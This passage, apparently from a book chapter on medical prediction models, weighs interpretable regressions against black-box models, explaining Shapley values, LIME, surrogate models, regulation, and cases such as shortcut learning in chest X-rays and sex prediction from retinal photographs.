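Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that people wrongly assume a more accurate model must be harder to understand. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful predictors, where she says simple and complex models often perform about equally well once the data are properly prepared. In one of her examples, a few short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial criminal justice score that used far more information. She also argues that an interpretable model can become more accurate, because researchers who can see its mistakes can fix the data.

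She also has a general reason to expect that a good simple model exists. For most datasets there are many models with almost the same accuracy. Statisticians call them the Rashomon set, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Breiman used the name for his observation that very different regressions can fit equally well. Rudin's argument goes as follows:

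1. Choose a tolerance, such as an AUC within 0.01 of the best model's.
2. Collect every model that meets it.
3. If the data are noisy, or do not pin down the relationship closely, this collection is large and varied.
4. A large and varied collection probably contains at least one model that a person can read.

This argument fits medicine well because clinical outcomes are noisy, but its last step is only probable. Nobody can check every possible model, and a simple model may exist but be hard to find. Rudin acknowledges that finding the best short rule list or points score can be computationally hard and takes knowledge of the field. A hospital with one data analyst may get a better model by running TabPFN for an afternoon than by searching for a simple one.

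The results from Wu and colleagues are weaker counterexamples than they seem, because the settings listed for the logistic regression cover only the penalty, with no curves or interactions. An additive model might have closed some of the gap in the blood-clot data, but it might not have, since fitting curves also requires enough patients. In Ebrahim's simulations with 200 patients, the additive model had the worst calibration of all the methods compared.

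Equally accurate models can disagree about which predictors matter, as Breiman pointed out, and this is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about disease from coefficients. The stomach cancer study contains a small Rashomon set, a group of models with nearly the same accuracy. The five-marker regression had an AUC of 0.830 at the other hospitals. A version with only the three stress-hormone and nutrition markers had 0.831, and one with only the two inflammation markers had 0.830. A doctor given the three-marker model would conclude that the patient's hormones and nutrition determine how well the treatment works, while a doctor given the two-marker model would conclude that inflammation does. Both models are easy to read, but the markers are so closely correlated that the data can't separate the two explanations.

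Rudin's argument therefore gives researchers a good reason to look for a readable model when they want to predict, but it weakens the claim that whichever one they publish explains the disease.

### Turning a black box into a chart

A nomogram is a printed chart for calculating risk by hand. The doctor finds the patient's value for each predictor on a scale, adds up the points, and reads the risk from a final line. Nine of the 18 studies in the review by Sun and colleagues presented their model as a nomogram. Nomograms suit regression because the terms of a regression add up.

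The rmlnomogram package for the statistics program R can now turn a black-box model into a chart, even though the model's prediction is not a sum of separate terms. The package lists the model's predictions for every combination of inputs in rows, and a doctor finds the row that matches the patient. The chart contains the model's own predictions, so the conversion loses no accuracy, and a clinic without reliable computers can use it.

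The method works only for small models. Five yes-or-no predictors need 32 rows, ten need 1,024, and twenty need more than a million. The package allows only one continuous predictor, so researchers have to cut the others into ranges, which can slightly reduce accuracy, as it did in the pneumonia data. Black boxes have their clearest advantage with images and long records, which can't be listed in a chart.

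A chart like this is easier to check than a neural network, because a doctor can notice that risk drops in a row where it should rise. But it does not make the model interpretable in the way a regression is, because it shows the predicted risk for each kind of patient without the calculation behind it. An equation that imitates the black box would show a calculation, though the ones GPT-6 Astra wrote for the stroke models were barely readable.

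### When the black box really is more accurate

In Wu and colleagues' study of blood clots, given one patient who would develop a clot and one who wouldn't, TabPFN picked the right one about 78 times in 100 and the regression about 69 times. If that gap holds elsewhere, a hospital would have to decide whether its doctors' ability to read the regression justifies the lower accuracy.

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019 that medicine should not give up accuracy for interpretability. Doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still do not fully know how lithium steadies mood in bipolar disorder. Theories about mechanisms have often been wrong, and treatments based on them have harmed patients. London thinks doctors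 should ask for careful evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a particular use, and that demanding an explanation as well could lead to deaths.

The history of HDL and vitamin E supports his point about mechanisms, but his analogy with drugs has a gap. Doctors trust aspirin because trials measured what happened to people who took it. An AUC measures how well a model ranks patients who received the usual treatment, and the pneumonia model ranked asthmatics very well. For the analogy to hold, someone would have to test whether patients do better when doctors use the black box, and most published comparisons report only the AUC.

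The philosophers Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argue that a less accurate interpretable model may do patients more good than a more accurate black box. They think the accuracy that matters to patients is that of doctors using the system, which can differ from the accuracy of the system alone. A doctor who cannot see why a model gives a high risk may ignore it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. If doctors prefer interpretable systems, designers already have a reason to build them, because a system can't help patients if doctors don't use it. The three also think this preference can be justified.

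So far there is little evidence that seeing a model's coefficients helps doctors use it better. It did not help people in the apartment-price experiments, and we can't assume that doctors would be different. Hatherley and his colleagues' argument is strongest when the accuracy gap is small and doctors have information the model lacks, as with the patient in septic shock whose records don't mention a recent stay in another hospital.

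Thomas Grote, a philosopher at the University of Tübingen, thinks opacity is a problem only to the extent that it gets in the way of two practical aims, making sure a model works on new patients and helping doctors and machines decide well together. He compares explaining a black box afterwards, relying on its track record, and building an interpretable model from the start, and considers the last the most promising. On this view, simplicity alone doesn't justify an interpretable model, which must also serve those aims.

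The most useful question seems to be whether the benefit of reading a model justifies the accuracy lost, because the answer can differ between uses. For a short table of predictors, the loss is usually small enough that even a modest benefit justifies it. For the hip scans, a readable model would have left more than half of the first-year cases out of its top risk group, and it is hard to see what a doctor could gain from reading it that would make up for that.

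### What the rules require

In the United States, under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, so it does not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them. The Giannella score on a screen could easily meet this condition because it shows four predictors and their points. A neural network that gives only a number would have difficulty meeting it.

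Software that fails the condition is still allowed, but the FDA regulates it as a device, and the manufacturer has to show that it is safe and effective for its intended use. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, most of them for radiology. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals, however readable it is. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its interpretation of some of the other conditions, but the independent review condition is in the statute, so only Congress can remove it.

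Under the EU's medical device regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is a device whether or not anyone can follow how it works, and most of it needs an assessment by an outside body. The AI Act of 2024 classes AI in devices that need this assessment as high-risk and adds duties for its makers, though these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Makers will have to design the system so that users can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and so that a person can oversee and override it. The Act does not require a model whose calculation a doctor can follow, so a black box with good instructions, known error rates and clear warnings could comply.

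The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk AI. The right covers listed uses, including emergency triage of patients, but not AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. If a neural network misjudges a patient's scan, the patient would usually have to rely on doctors' ordinary duty to explain their decisions, and the doctor may not know why the network gave its answer.

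## Explaining a black-box model after it is trained

When a neural network predicts a high risk for a patient, her doctor will want to know which of her characteristics raised the prediction. Researchers have written programs that show this for almost any model by changing the inputs and recording how the prediction changes. The result, called a post hoc explanation, usually looks much like a regression table, with one positive or negative number per predictor. Clinical papers about black-box models now often include one.

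### Shapley values

The most widely used method, SHAP, comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a group's winnings fairly among players who had contributed different amounts. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied the idea to predictions. In SHAP, the players are the predictors, and the winnings are the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a 15% risk in a population where the average is 10%. Age might contribute +2 percentage points, blood pressure +4 and current medication −1.

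What a predictor contributes depends on which other predictors the calculation already includes. Shapley's solution was to add the players in every possible order and average the results:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

Here φⱼ is the Shapley value of predictor j, and n is the number of predictors. The sum runs over every set S of predictors that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of predictors in S. v(S) is the average prediction when the predictors in S have the patient's values and the others vary as they do in a reference group. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the predictors in which exactly those in S come before j.

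Two predictors can be ordered in only two ways. Suppose a black-box model predicts these risks of bloodstream infection for carriers of resistant *Klebsiella*, and each cell contains a quarter of the reference group.

| | No further colonised site | Further colonised site |
|---|---|---|
| No chemotherapy | 4% | 12% |
| Chemotherapy | 8% | 40% |

The average risk is 16%. For a patient with both risk factors, the model predicts 40%, and the calculation for chemotherapy goes like this:

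1. If chemotherapy comes first, the average prediction rises from 16% to 24% (halfway between 8% and 40%), a gain of 8 points.
2. If it comes after the colonised site, the prediction rises from 26% to 40%, a gain of 14 points.
3. The Shapley value is the average of the two, 11 points.

The same steps give the colonised site 13 points. Together the two values make up the 24 points between this patient and the average.

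Without chemotherapy, the model would have given this patient a risk of 12%, which is 28 points lower, although the Shapley value of chemotherapy for her is only 11 points. For a patient who has had chemotherapy but has no further site, the Shapley value of chemotherapy is 5 points, and without it the prediction would fall by 4.

The values also depend on the reference group. If that group came from a cancer ward where everyone had had chemotherapy, chemotherapy would get a value of 0 for the first patient, even though she and the model had not changed.

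*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes similar misreadings. A doctor who sees that a 43-year-old patient has a Shapley value of −0.22 for age may assume that similar patients of about that age have similar values, or that the predicted risk would be higher if the patient were older. Neither has to be true for a black box. In an additive model, patients of the same age always have the same value for age, and changing only the patient's age changes the prediction by exactly the difference between the values at the two ages. But even in an additive model, a single value of −0.22 does not show whether the predicted risk rises or falls with age.

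### Shapley values for a logistic regression

In a logistic regression, the calculation becomes very simple if the predictors are independent of one another. On the log-odds scale, replacing the average value of a predictor with the patient's own value always changes the weighted sum by the same amount, whichever other predictors came before it. Every term in Shapley's average is therefore equal, and the result is:

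φⱼ = βⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

The Shapley value is the coefficient multiplied by the patient's difference from the average. In the Giannella score, the coefficient for chemotherapy is 1.12. In a hospital where 20% of carriers have had chemotherapy, a patient who has had it gets 1.12 × 0.8 = 0.90, and one who has not gets −0.22. In a hospital where 60% have had it, the values are 0.45 and −0.67. The difference between the two patients is 1.12 in both hospitals, which corresponds to the odds ratio of 3.07, but someone who sees only one patient's chart can't work out this difference.

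Researchers usually rank predictors by their average absolute Shapley value. This has an advantage over the odds ratio because it accounts for how common each characteristic is and does not depend on the unit of measurement. If half of carriers have been in intensive care and the coefficient for intensive care is 0.50, intensive care averages 0.25. Chemotherapy averages 0.36 if 20% of carriers have had it but only 0.11 if 5% have. The ranking correctly shows which predictors change the predictions most in each hospital, but it can reverse between hospitals that use the same equation.

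The formula contains the coefficient, so anything that stops an odds ratio from measuring an effect, such as confounding, also stops a Shapley value from measuring one. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, demonstrated this with a black-box model. They simulated 20,000 hospital patients, so they knew what caused kidney disease, and trained a boosted-tree model on four predictors. The model predicted well on 100,000 new simulated patients, with an AUC of 0.80 and good calibration, but its Shapley plot was misleading about the causes.

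| Predictor | True effect on kidney disease | In the Shapley plot | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | None | Most important, raises risk | Insulin stood in for diabetes, which was not in the data |
| Age | Raises risk | Lowers risk | Only hospital patients were in the data, and both age and kidney disease put people in hospital |
| Smoking | Raises risk through high blood pressure | Least important | Blood pressure was also a predictor |

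Someone who took the plot as advice might stop patients' insulin. Carriero and colleagues stress that a fully transparent model would have the same problem. They also point out that the strange result for age accurately describes hospital patients, so doctors in similar hospitals need not reject the model because of it. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* warns against rejecting a model because its explanation looks strange, and against trusting one because its explanation looks plausible.

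A predictor can have a nonzero Shapley value without having any connection to the disease. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (2026), the disease and an unrelated condition both influence a test result. A model that includes the unrelated condition can predict the disease more accurately from the test result, so the condition affects the prediction and gets a nonzero Shapley value.

When predictors are correlated, two ways of calculating v(S) can give different answers. Software can fill in the missing predictors from the whole reference group, which creates impossible patients, such as one with diabetes and a Charlson index of 0. Or it can fill them in only from patients who resemble the patient whose prediction is being explained, but then a predictor the model never uses can get credit because it is correlated with one the model does use.

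Odds ratios also come with a standard confidence interval, but Shapley plots usually have none. The usual plot has one dot per patient, so the spread of the dots shows how much the values vary between patients, not how uncertain they are. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* states that Shapley values for complex records or rare outcomes can change substantially when researchers resample the patients, and it recommends publishing intervals obtained by resampling. Statisticians are developing more formal methods, as in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026).

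### Shapley rankings in clinical papers

Caterson (2024) reviewed 76 publications that explained models trained on health records in *The application of explainable artificial intelligence XAI in electronic health record research*. SHAP appeared in 63 of them, and the review found little critical appraisal of whether the explanations were valid or robust. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a review of models for sepsis, 64 studies reported an explanation. Most gave a single ranking of predictors for all patients, and few connected it to a treatment decision. Treatment with vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure, was among the most common predictors. Doctors give these drugs to the sickest patients, so their high rank is weak evidence about whether they do harm.

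Neither review counts how many papers present their ranking as a list of causes, but examples are easy to find. *Unveiling the non-linear synergistic effects of smoking and aging on cataract-AMD comorbidity*, a study of two eye diseases, treats negative Shapley values as "a protective effect". *Comparing risk factors in severe COVID-19 using machine learning* uses similar wording. *Multimodal Visualization and Explainable Machine Learning–Driven Markers Enable Early Identification*, a heart study, states that SHAP provides "a scientific basis for formulating individualized therapeutic strategies".

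Calling a factor "protective" because its Shapley value is negative can be wrong even if the model has every cause right. Suppose the patients in a study smoke eight cigarettes a day on average, and each cigarette raises the risk. A man who smokes five a day has a negative Shapley value for smoking because he smokes less than average, even though smoking harms him.

Other researchers have been more careful. In *Antibiotic-associated adverse events in bone and joint infections*, a study of side-effect reports, five of the top 20 predictors of a severe outcome described the report rather than the patient, such as the year and whether a physician had filed it. The researchers warned readers not to interpret these as causes. The SHAP software's documentation includes a page called *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*.

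Shapley values are more useful for finding mistakes in data. *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management* describes a deep-learning model that predicts who will develop high blood pressure. Some blood-pressure drugs had high Shapley values, which suggested that certain patients already had the disease but lacked a diagnosis code. After consulting clinicians, the researchers removed these patients and retrained the model. Its AUC fell from 0.924 to 0.922 because those patients had been easy to predict. Doctors made the same kind of discovery by reading the pneumonia curves.

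### LIME and surrogate regressions

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, was published in 2016 by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin. It explains one prediction by fitting a small regression around one patient:

1. The program makes many slightly altered copies of the patient, often about 1,000.
2. It records the black box's prediction for each copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the patient.
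4. It fits a weighted linear regression to the predictions, and the coefficients are the explanation.

A linear regression can work here because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range. But someone has to choose that range. If the black box's predicted risk jumps at age 67, the coefficient for age in a 64-year-old could be almost zero or large, depending on how many of the copies are over 67.

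A global surrogate is a regression that approximates a black-box model across all patients. Researchers fit it to the model's predictions rather than to the patients' actual outcomes. The equations that GPT-6 Astra wrote for the stroke models were global surrogates.

### Can an explanation be faithful?

Cynthia Rudin, who doubts that medicine has to trade accuracy for interpretability, also objects to post hoc explanations in principle. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), an early version of her 2019 article, she argues that an explanation must be wrong for some patients, because if it matched the black box for every patient, we could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of patients misdescribes it for the other 10%, and the doctor doesn't know which patients those are.

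An explanation can also match the predictions and still misdescribe how the model makes them. Rudin's example is again COMPAS, the commercial rearrest score. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race at all. It seems to be nonlinear, and a linear model of a nonlinear score leaves errors that a correlated predictor such as race can partly absorb. She suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

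For images, the usual explanation is a heat map that highlights the areas that most influenced the prediction. Rudin shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, and they are nearly identical for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". "The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care", by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam (*Lancet Digital Health*, 2021), raises the same problem. A bright patch on a chest X-ray does not show whether the network responded to cloudy lung tissue, the outline of the heart or some quirk of the image. Doctors tend to assume that it responded to whatever they would have looked at. Ghassemi and her colleagues accept that explanations help developers check a model's general behaviour, but they do not think explanations can justify a decision about an individual patient. They would rely on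 thorough testing of the model instead.

How unfaithful an explanation appears depends partly on the test used. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested whether they could rebuild a model's predictions from its explanation alone. For each predictor, they made a curve by averaging the Shapley values of patients or other cases with similar values of that predictor. They then added up the curves for new cases and compared the totals with the black box's predictions. They did this for four kinds of black box on 13 datasets, using both Shapley values and LIME.

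The rebuilt predictions accounted for 80% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions with SHAP and 54% with LIME. LIME missed much of the variation because it shrinks its coefficients, which made them too small. When Selbæk and Hammer rescaled the curves, the share accounted for rose to 76% with LIME and 82% with SHAP. As a check, they shuffled the values within each SHAP curve, and the rebuilt predictions then matched the black boxes' predictions less well than giving every case the average.

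They also measured how well the rebuilt predictions ranked the real outcomes. Three of the eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes were medical.

| Predictions from | AUC |
|---|---|
| The black boxes, on average | 0.917 |
| An additive model fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
| SHAP curves | 0.895 |
| A linear model | 0.883 |
| LIME curves | 0.845 |

The SHAP curves lost only about 0.02 of AUC, which is reasonable evidence against the claim that explanations are worthless. It does not fully answer Rudin's objection, because the curves still missed a fifth of the variation in predictions, and an average can hide large errors for some patients. In the invented *Klebsiella* table, this method gives 34% instead of 40% for a patient with both risk factors, and an impossible −2% for a patient with neither.

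The missing part is mostly interactions, which separate curves can't represent. As Selbæk and Hammer point out, a researcher who explains a black box with one curve per predictor gives up the same information as one who fits an additive model. The black box still uses interactions to predict, which raised AUC by 0.017 in these datasets. The additive model is slightly less accurate, but its curves describe it completely. The comparison might be different with more medical datasets.

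### Regressions fitted to language models

Large language models can estimate a patient's risk from a written description, but they are harder to inspect than most clinical black boxes. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, invented 20,000 patients with randomly drawn values for 20 known risk factors for cardiovascular disease. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for each patient's ten-year risk, ten times per patient, and fitted linear regressions to the answers as surrogates for the models. The regressions accounted for 68% to 88% of the variation in the answers.

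Each coefficient is the number of percentage points by which the answer changed per unit of a risk factor.

| | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 14.6 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| Treatment for high blood pressure | 9.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Waist–hip ratio | 0.43 | 3.95 | −0.31 |
| Uric acid | 0.035 | 0.053 | −0.046 |

A high waist–hip ratio is an established risk factor, but Gemini's coefficient for it was slightly negative and could have been zero. Its coefficient for uric acid was clearly negative, which contradicts the medical literature.

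These coefficients are easier to interpret in one respect than those from patient records, because Han and colleagues drew each characteristic independently, so nothing confounds them. They measure how a change in the prompt affects the language model's answer. The regression included no patient outcomes, so the coefficients can't show what diabetes does to the heart. GPT-4 added nine points for patients on blood-pressure drugs, although trials show that these drugs prevent heart attacks and strokes. It probably picked up the association from texts about the kind of people who need them. The confidence intervals are narrow because there were 200,000 answers per model, and more answers would narrow them further without adding any evidence about disease.

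The surrogates still predicted real outcomes fairly well. Han and colleagues tested them on 357,113 people in the UK Biobank. The GPT-4 surrogate had a C-index of 0.736, compared with 0.726 for the standard American risk equations. Its average predicted risk was 13.7%, but only 6.4% of these people had a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The language models had evidently learned a good deal of epidemiology from their training text, but not accurate levels of risk.

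The method is most useful for finding bias. Han and colleagues also asked the models to estimate kidney function for invented patients described as Black or white. With the same creatinine, age and sex, GPT-4's estimates were 15.3% higher for Black patients and Claude's were 22.7% higher, while Gemini's differed by less than 1%. The 2009 equation, since discarded, added 15.9% for Black patients. All three models date from 2023 or 2024 and their developers have since replaced them, so these figures are weak evidence about current models, but researchers could repeat the test on any new one.

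### Do explanations protect doctors from a bad model?

If explanations reveal how a model works, they should help doctors ignore it when it is faulty. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without a model's help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

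Some cases came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One of the biases was to predict pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays, and the heat maps for the biased predictions highlighted irrelevant areas.

| Help from AI | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
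|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 |
| Accurate model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, and that gain could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study used written cases rather than real patients and tested only one kind of explanation. A Shapley chart with a long bar labelled "age" might have exposed the bias better than a bright patch on an X-ray, though participants in the apartment-price experiments could see the coefficients and still missed an obviously bad estimate.

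A later experiment suggests that a clearer explanation can make doctors more willing to accept wrong advice as well as right advice. In a 2024 study in *Radiology*, Drew Prinster and colleagues gave 220 physicians chest X-ray cases with advice that appeared to come from an AI. The explanation was either a box around the suspicious area or a comparison with similar images from other patients. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with the box and 85.3% with the comparison. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with the box and 26.1% with the comparison. Physicians also made up their minds about the advice faster with the box, whether or not it was correct.

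## Disease findings that came from black-box models

Researchers who study a disease have longer to think than the doctors in these experiments, who had to judge one patient at a time, and they can test an idea on thousands of new patients. A black-box model could therefore lead them to something new even if its explanations are little help to doctors treating patients, and this has happened several times. In most cases the researchers found an association and needed a much simpler model to state it.

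### Pain in the knee

Black Americans with osteoarthritis of the knee, a disease that wears down the joint, report more pain than white Americans whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress. Or radiologists might be missing something inside the knee, since doctors developed the usual grading scale decades ago in white British patients. A cause outside the knee would suggest psychological and social support, while a cause inside it would suggest physiotherapy, drugs or surgery.

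In 2021 Emma Pierson, Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues tried to decide between the two with a neural network. They trained it on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients, mainly to predict the pain that each patient had reported on a 100-point questionnaire. They also had it predict the radiologists' grades and 18 other X-ray features, to steer it towards features that matter medically. They then treated its prediction of pain as a new measure of severity in 1,295 other patients and fitted a linear regression:

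pain = β₀ + β₁ × (patient is Black) + β₂ × severity

Here β₁ is the gap in pain between Black patients and other patients with equally severe disease.

| Measure of severity | Gap in pain, in points | Share of the gap accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | – |
| Radiologist's grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 | 43% |

The network supplied a column of numbers, and the finding is a change in one interpretable coefficient. National Academies slides on the study include the conclusion that if a knee image predicts pain, the pain "is in the knee".

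That conclusion holds only if the network used the joint rather than traces of race, weight or the clinic visible in the X-ray. The researchers found no sign that it relied on the clinic or on body weight alone, and it predicted pain better than the radiologists' grades even within racial groups. Its predictions therefore reflected more than race, but some of the 43% could still come from the network detecting race.

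Pierson and her colleagues also trained the network without any Black patients, so it had little chance to learn race as a stand-in for pain. Its predictions still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the radiologists' grades did, or roughly a fifth of the gap. Networks trained on equally large, racially mixed groups averaged 4.9 times as much as the grades. The researchers think the mixed groups helped because they contained painful features that are rarer in white patients. That is plausible, but the difference would also appear if those networks had partly learned to use race.

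Standard radiological features account for 73% of the variation in the network's predictions, and the researchers could not identify what explains the rest. If doctors used the predictions instead of the radiographic grades to choose candidates for knee replacement, 22% of Black patients' knees would qualify instead of 11%. The study could not estimate the effect of surgery, so it does not show whether surgery would relieve the pain in those additional knees.

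### A network that identified the hospital

A network can use a knee X-ray to predict things that are certainly not in the knee. Dartmouth Health describes networks that predicted from knee X-rays, with surprising accuracy, whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the same collection that Pierson and her colleagues used. The networks had presumably detected something correlated with diet, such as age, sex or where the patient lived. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients and their outcomes differed so much between clinical centres that a network could predict outcomes partly by identifying which centre had taken the X-ray.

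Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed how large this problem can be in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) near Washington, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was the label on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. They trained a neural network on the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH and tested it on new patients.

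| Test patients | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The AUC of 0.931 comes mostly from telling the two hospitals apart. In the combined test, about nine in ten patients with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten patients without it came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, therefore gave an AUC of 0.861. A second network correctly identified an X-ray's hospital more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

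Zech and colleagues then drew 10,000 patients from each hospital, keeping the overall share with pneumonia at 5% and deliberately varying only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the shares were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence that the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals caused the network to use the shortcut.

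The network learned something about pneumonia, since it still ranked Indiana patients fairly well. But its score of 0.931 was not evidence of a new discovery about the lungs, because the network also relied on metal tokens in the images.

*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) reports the same weakness in COVID-19 networks, which were accurate on X-rays from sources they had been trained on but poor on X-rays from others. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, the main obstacle to generalization was that different makes of X-ray machine turn radiation into shades of grey differently.

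Testing at another hospital reveals shortcuts of this kind, but not those that exist everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network could learn to detect the tube and do well at every hospital, yet miss patients who have just arrived and have no tube. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records was also a shortcut that testing at another hospital would not reveal.

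### Sex and heart risk in the retina

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. They tested the networks on 12,026 other people from the UK Biobank and 999 patients from an American eye-screening service. The networks estimated age to within about 3.3 years on average and told men from women with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups. Doctors had not known that the retina differed between the sexes.

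The results for heart disease were weaker. A network given only the photograph predicted heart attacks, strokes and similar events over the next five years with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.72 for a standard European risk calculator. But age alone had an AUC of 0.66, and because the network could estimate age this well, its predictions may have relied largely on age. With only 150 events in the test group, the confidence intervals overlap. The photographs also accounted for only 36% of the variation in blood pressure and 9% of the variation in long-term blood sugar.

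Poplin and colleagues made heat maps to find out which parts of the eye mattered to the predictions. Ophthalmologists who did not know what each network predicted described 100 maps for each prediction. The maps for age, smoking and blood pressure mostly highlighted blood vessels, and those for sex highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The team made the maps from smaller, less accurate networks that it had trained separately, so the maps don't strictly explain the networks that produced the published results. Highlighting the optic disc also doesn't show how the disc differs between men and women.

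*Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) noted that nobody had yet replicated the sex result. Doctors who could not program later confirmed it in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, training their own network on UK Biobank photographs. The network classified 86.5% of new photographs from the same source correctly, and 78.6% of 252 photographs from an eye hospital. Eye disease explained much of the drop, because the network was right for 85.4% of the hospital's healthy eyes.

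Two teams then tried to describe how women's and men's eyes differ. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a logistic regression with 42 measured features of the eye, such as the angles of the main vessels and the colour around the optic disc. The team had learned from its coefficients that women tend to have a more oval disc, vessels closer to the centre of vision, and a greener tint around the disc.

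They report 80.4% accuracy for the regression and compare it with 97% for Poplin's networks. The 97% is an AUC. The 80.4% probably is too, since they measured accuracy by AUC and the average scores of men and women are about as far apart as an AUC of 0.8 implies. If so, the measurable features capture a good part of what the networks use, but far from all of it.

The other team, Parsa Delavari, Ipek Oruç and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, started from a network instead of a list of measurements. According to their abstract, *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, they derived nine hypotheses and tested them on new photographs. Five were confirmed. Male eyes had longer vessels, more branches, more junctions, more vessel cover in one quadrant, and a darker area around the disc. The team then taught 26 ophthalmologists to look for these features. The ophthalmologists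 had done no better than chance at telling male from female eyes before the training, and did much better afterwards.

This is the clearest case of people learning to see something from a black box, although it concerns healthy eyes rather than disease. The direction of causation is also clear, because the retina doesn't determine a person's sex. The mechanism is unknown. Yamashita and colleagues suspect sex hormones, because in one group of children their regression's accuracy rose from 56.3% at about eight and a half years old to 73.1% at eleven and a half, around the start of puberty. They also looked for a link between their sex score and disease. Women with high blood pressure or diabetes had slightly more "feminine" eyes, but in a regression that included all the factors, only sex was associated with the score.

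Progress on disease has been slower. *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, by Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, reviews networks that search retinal scans for anything unusual. These networks find markers of eye disease that doctors already know, and the reviewers hope they will find new ones in the future. Researchers at the University of Lausanne found that combining a retinal network with ordinary measurements of the eye predicted health more accurately than using either alone, and also pointed to more of the genes involved.

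### Turning a signal into a hypothesis

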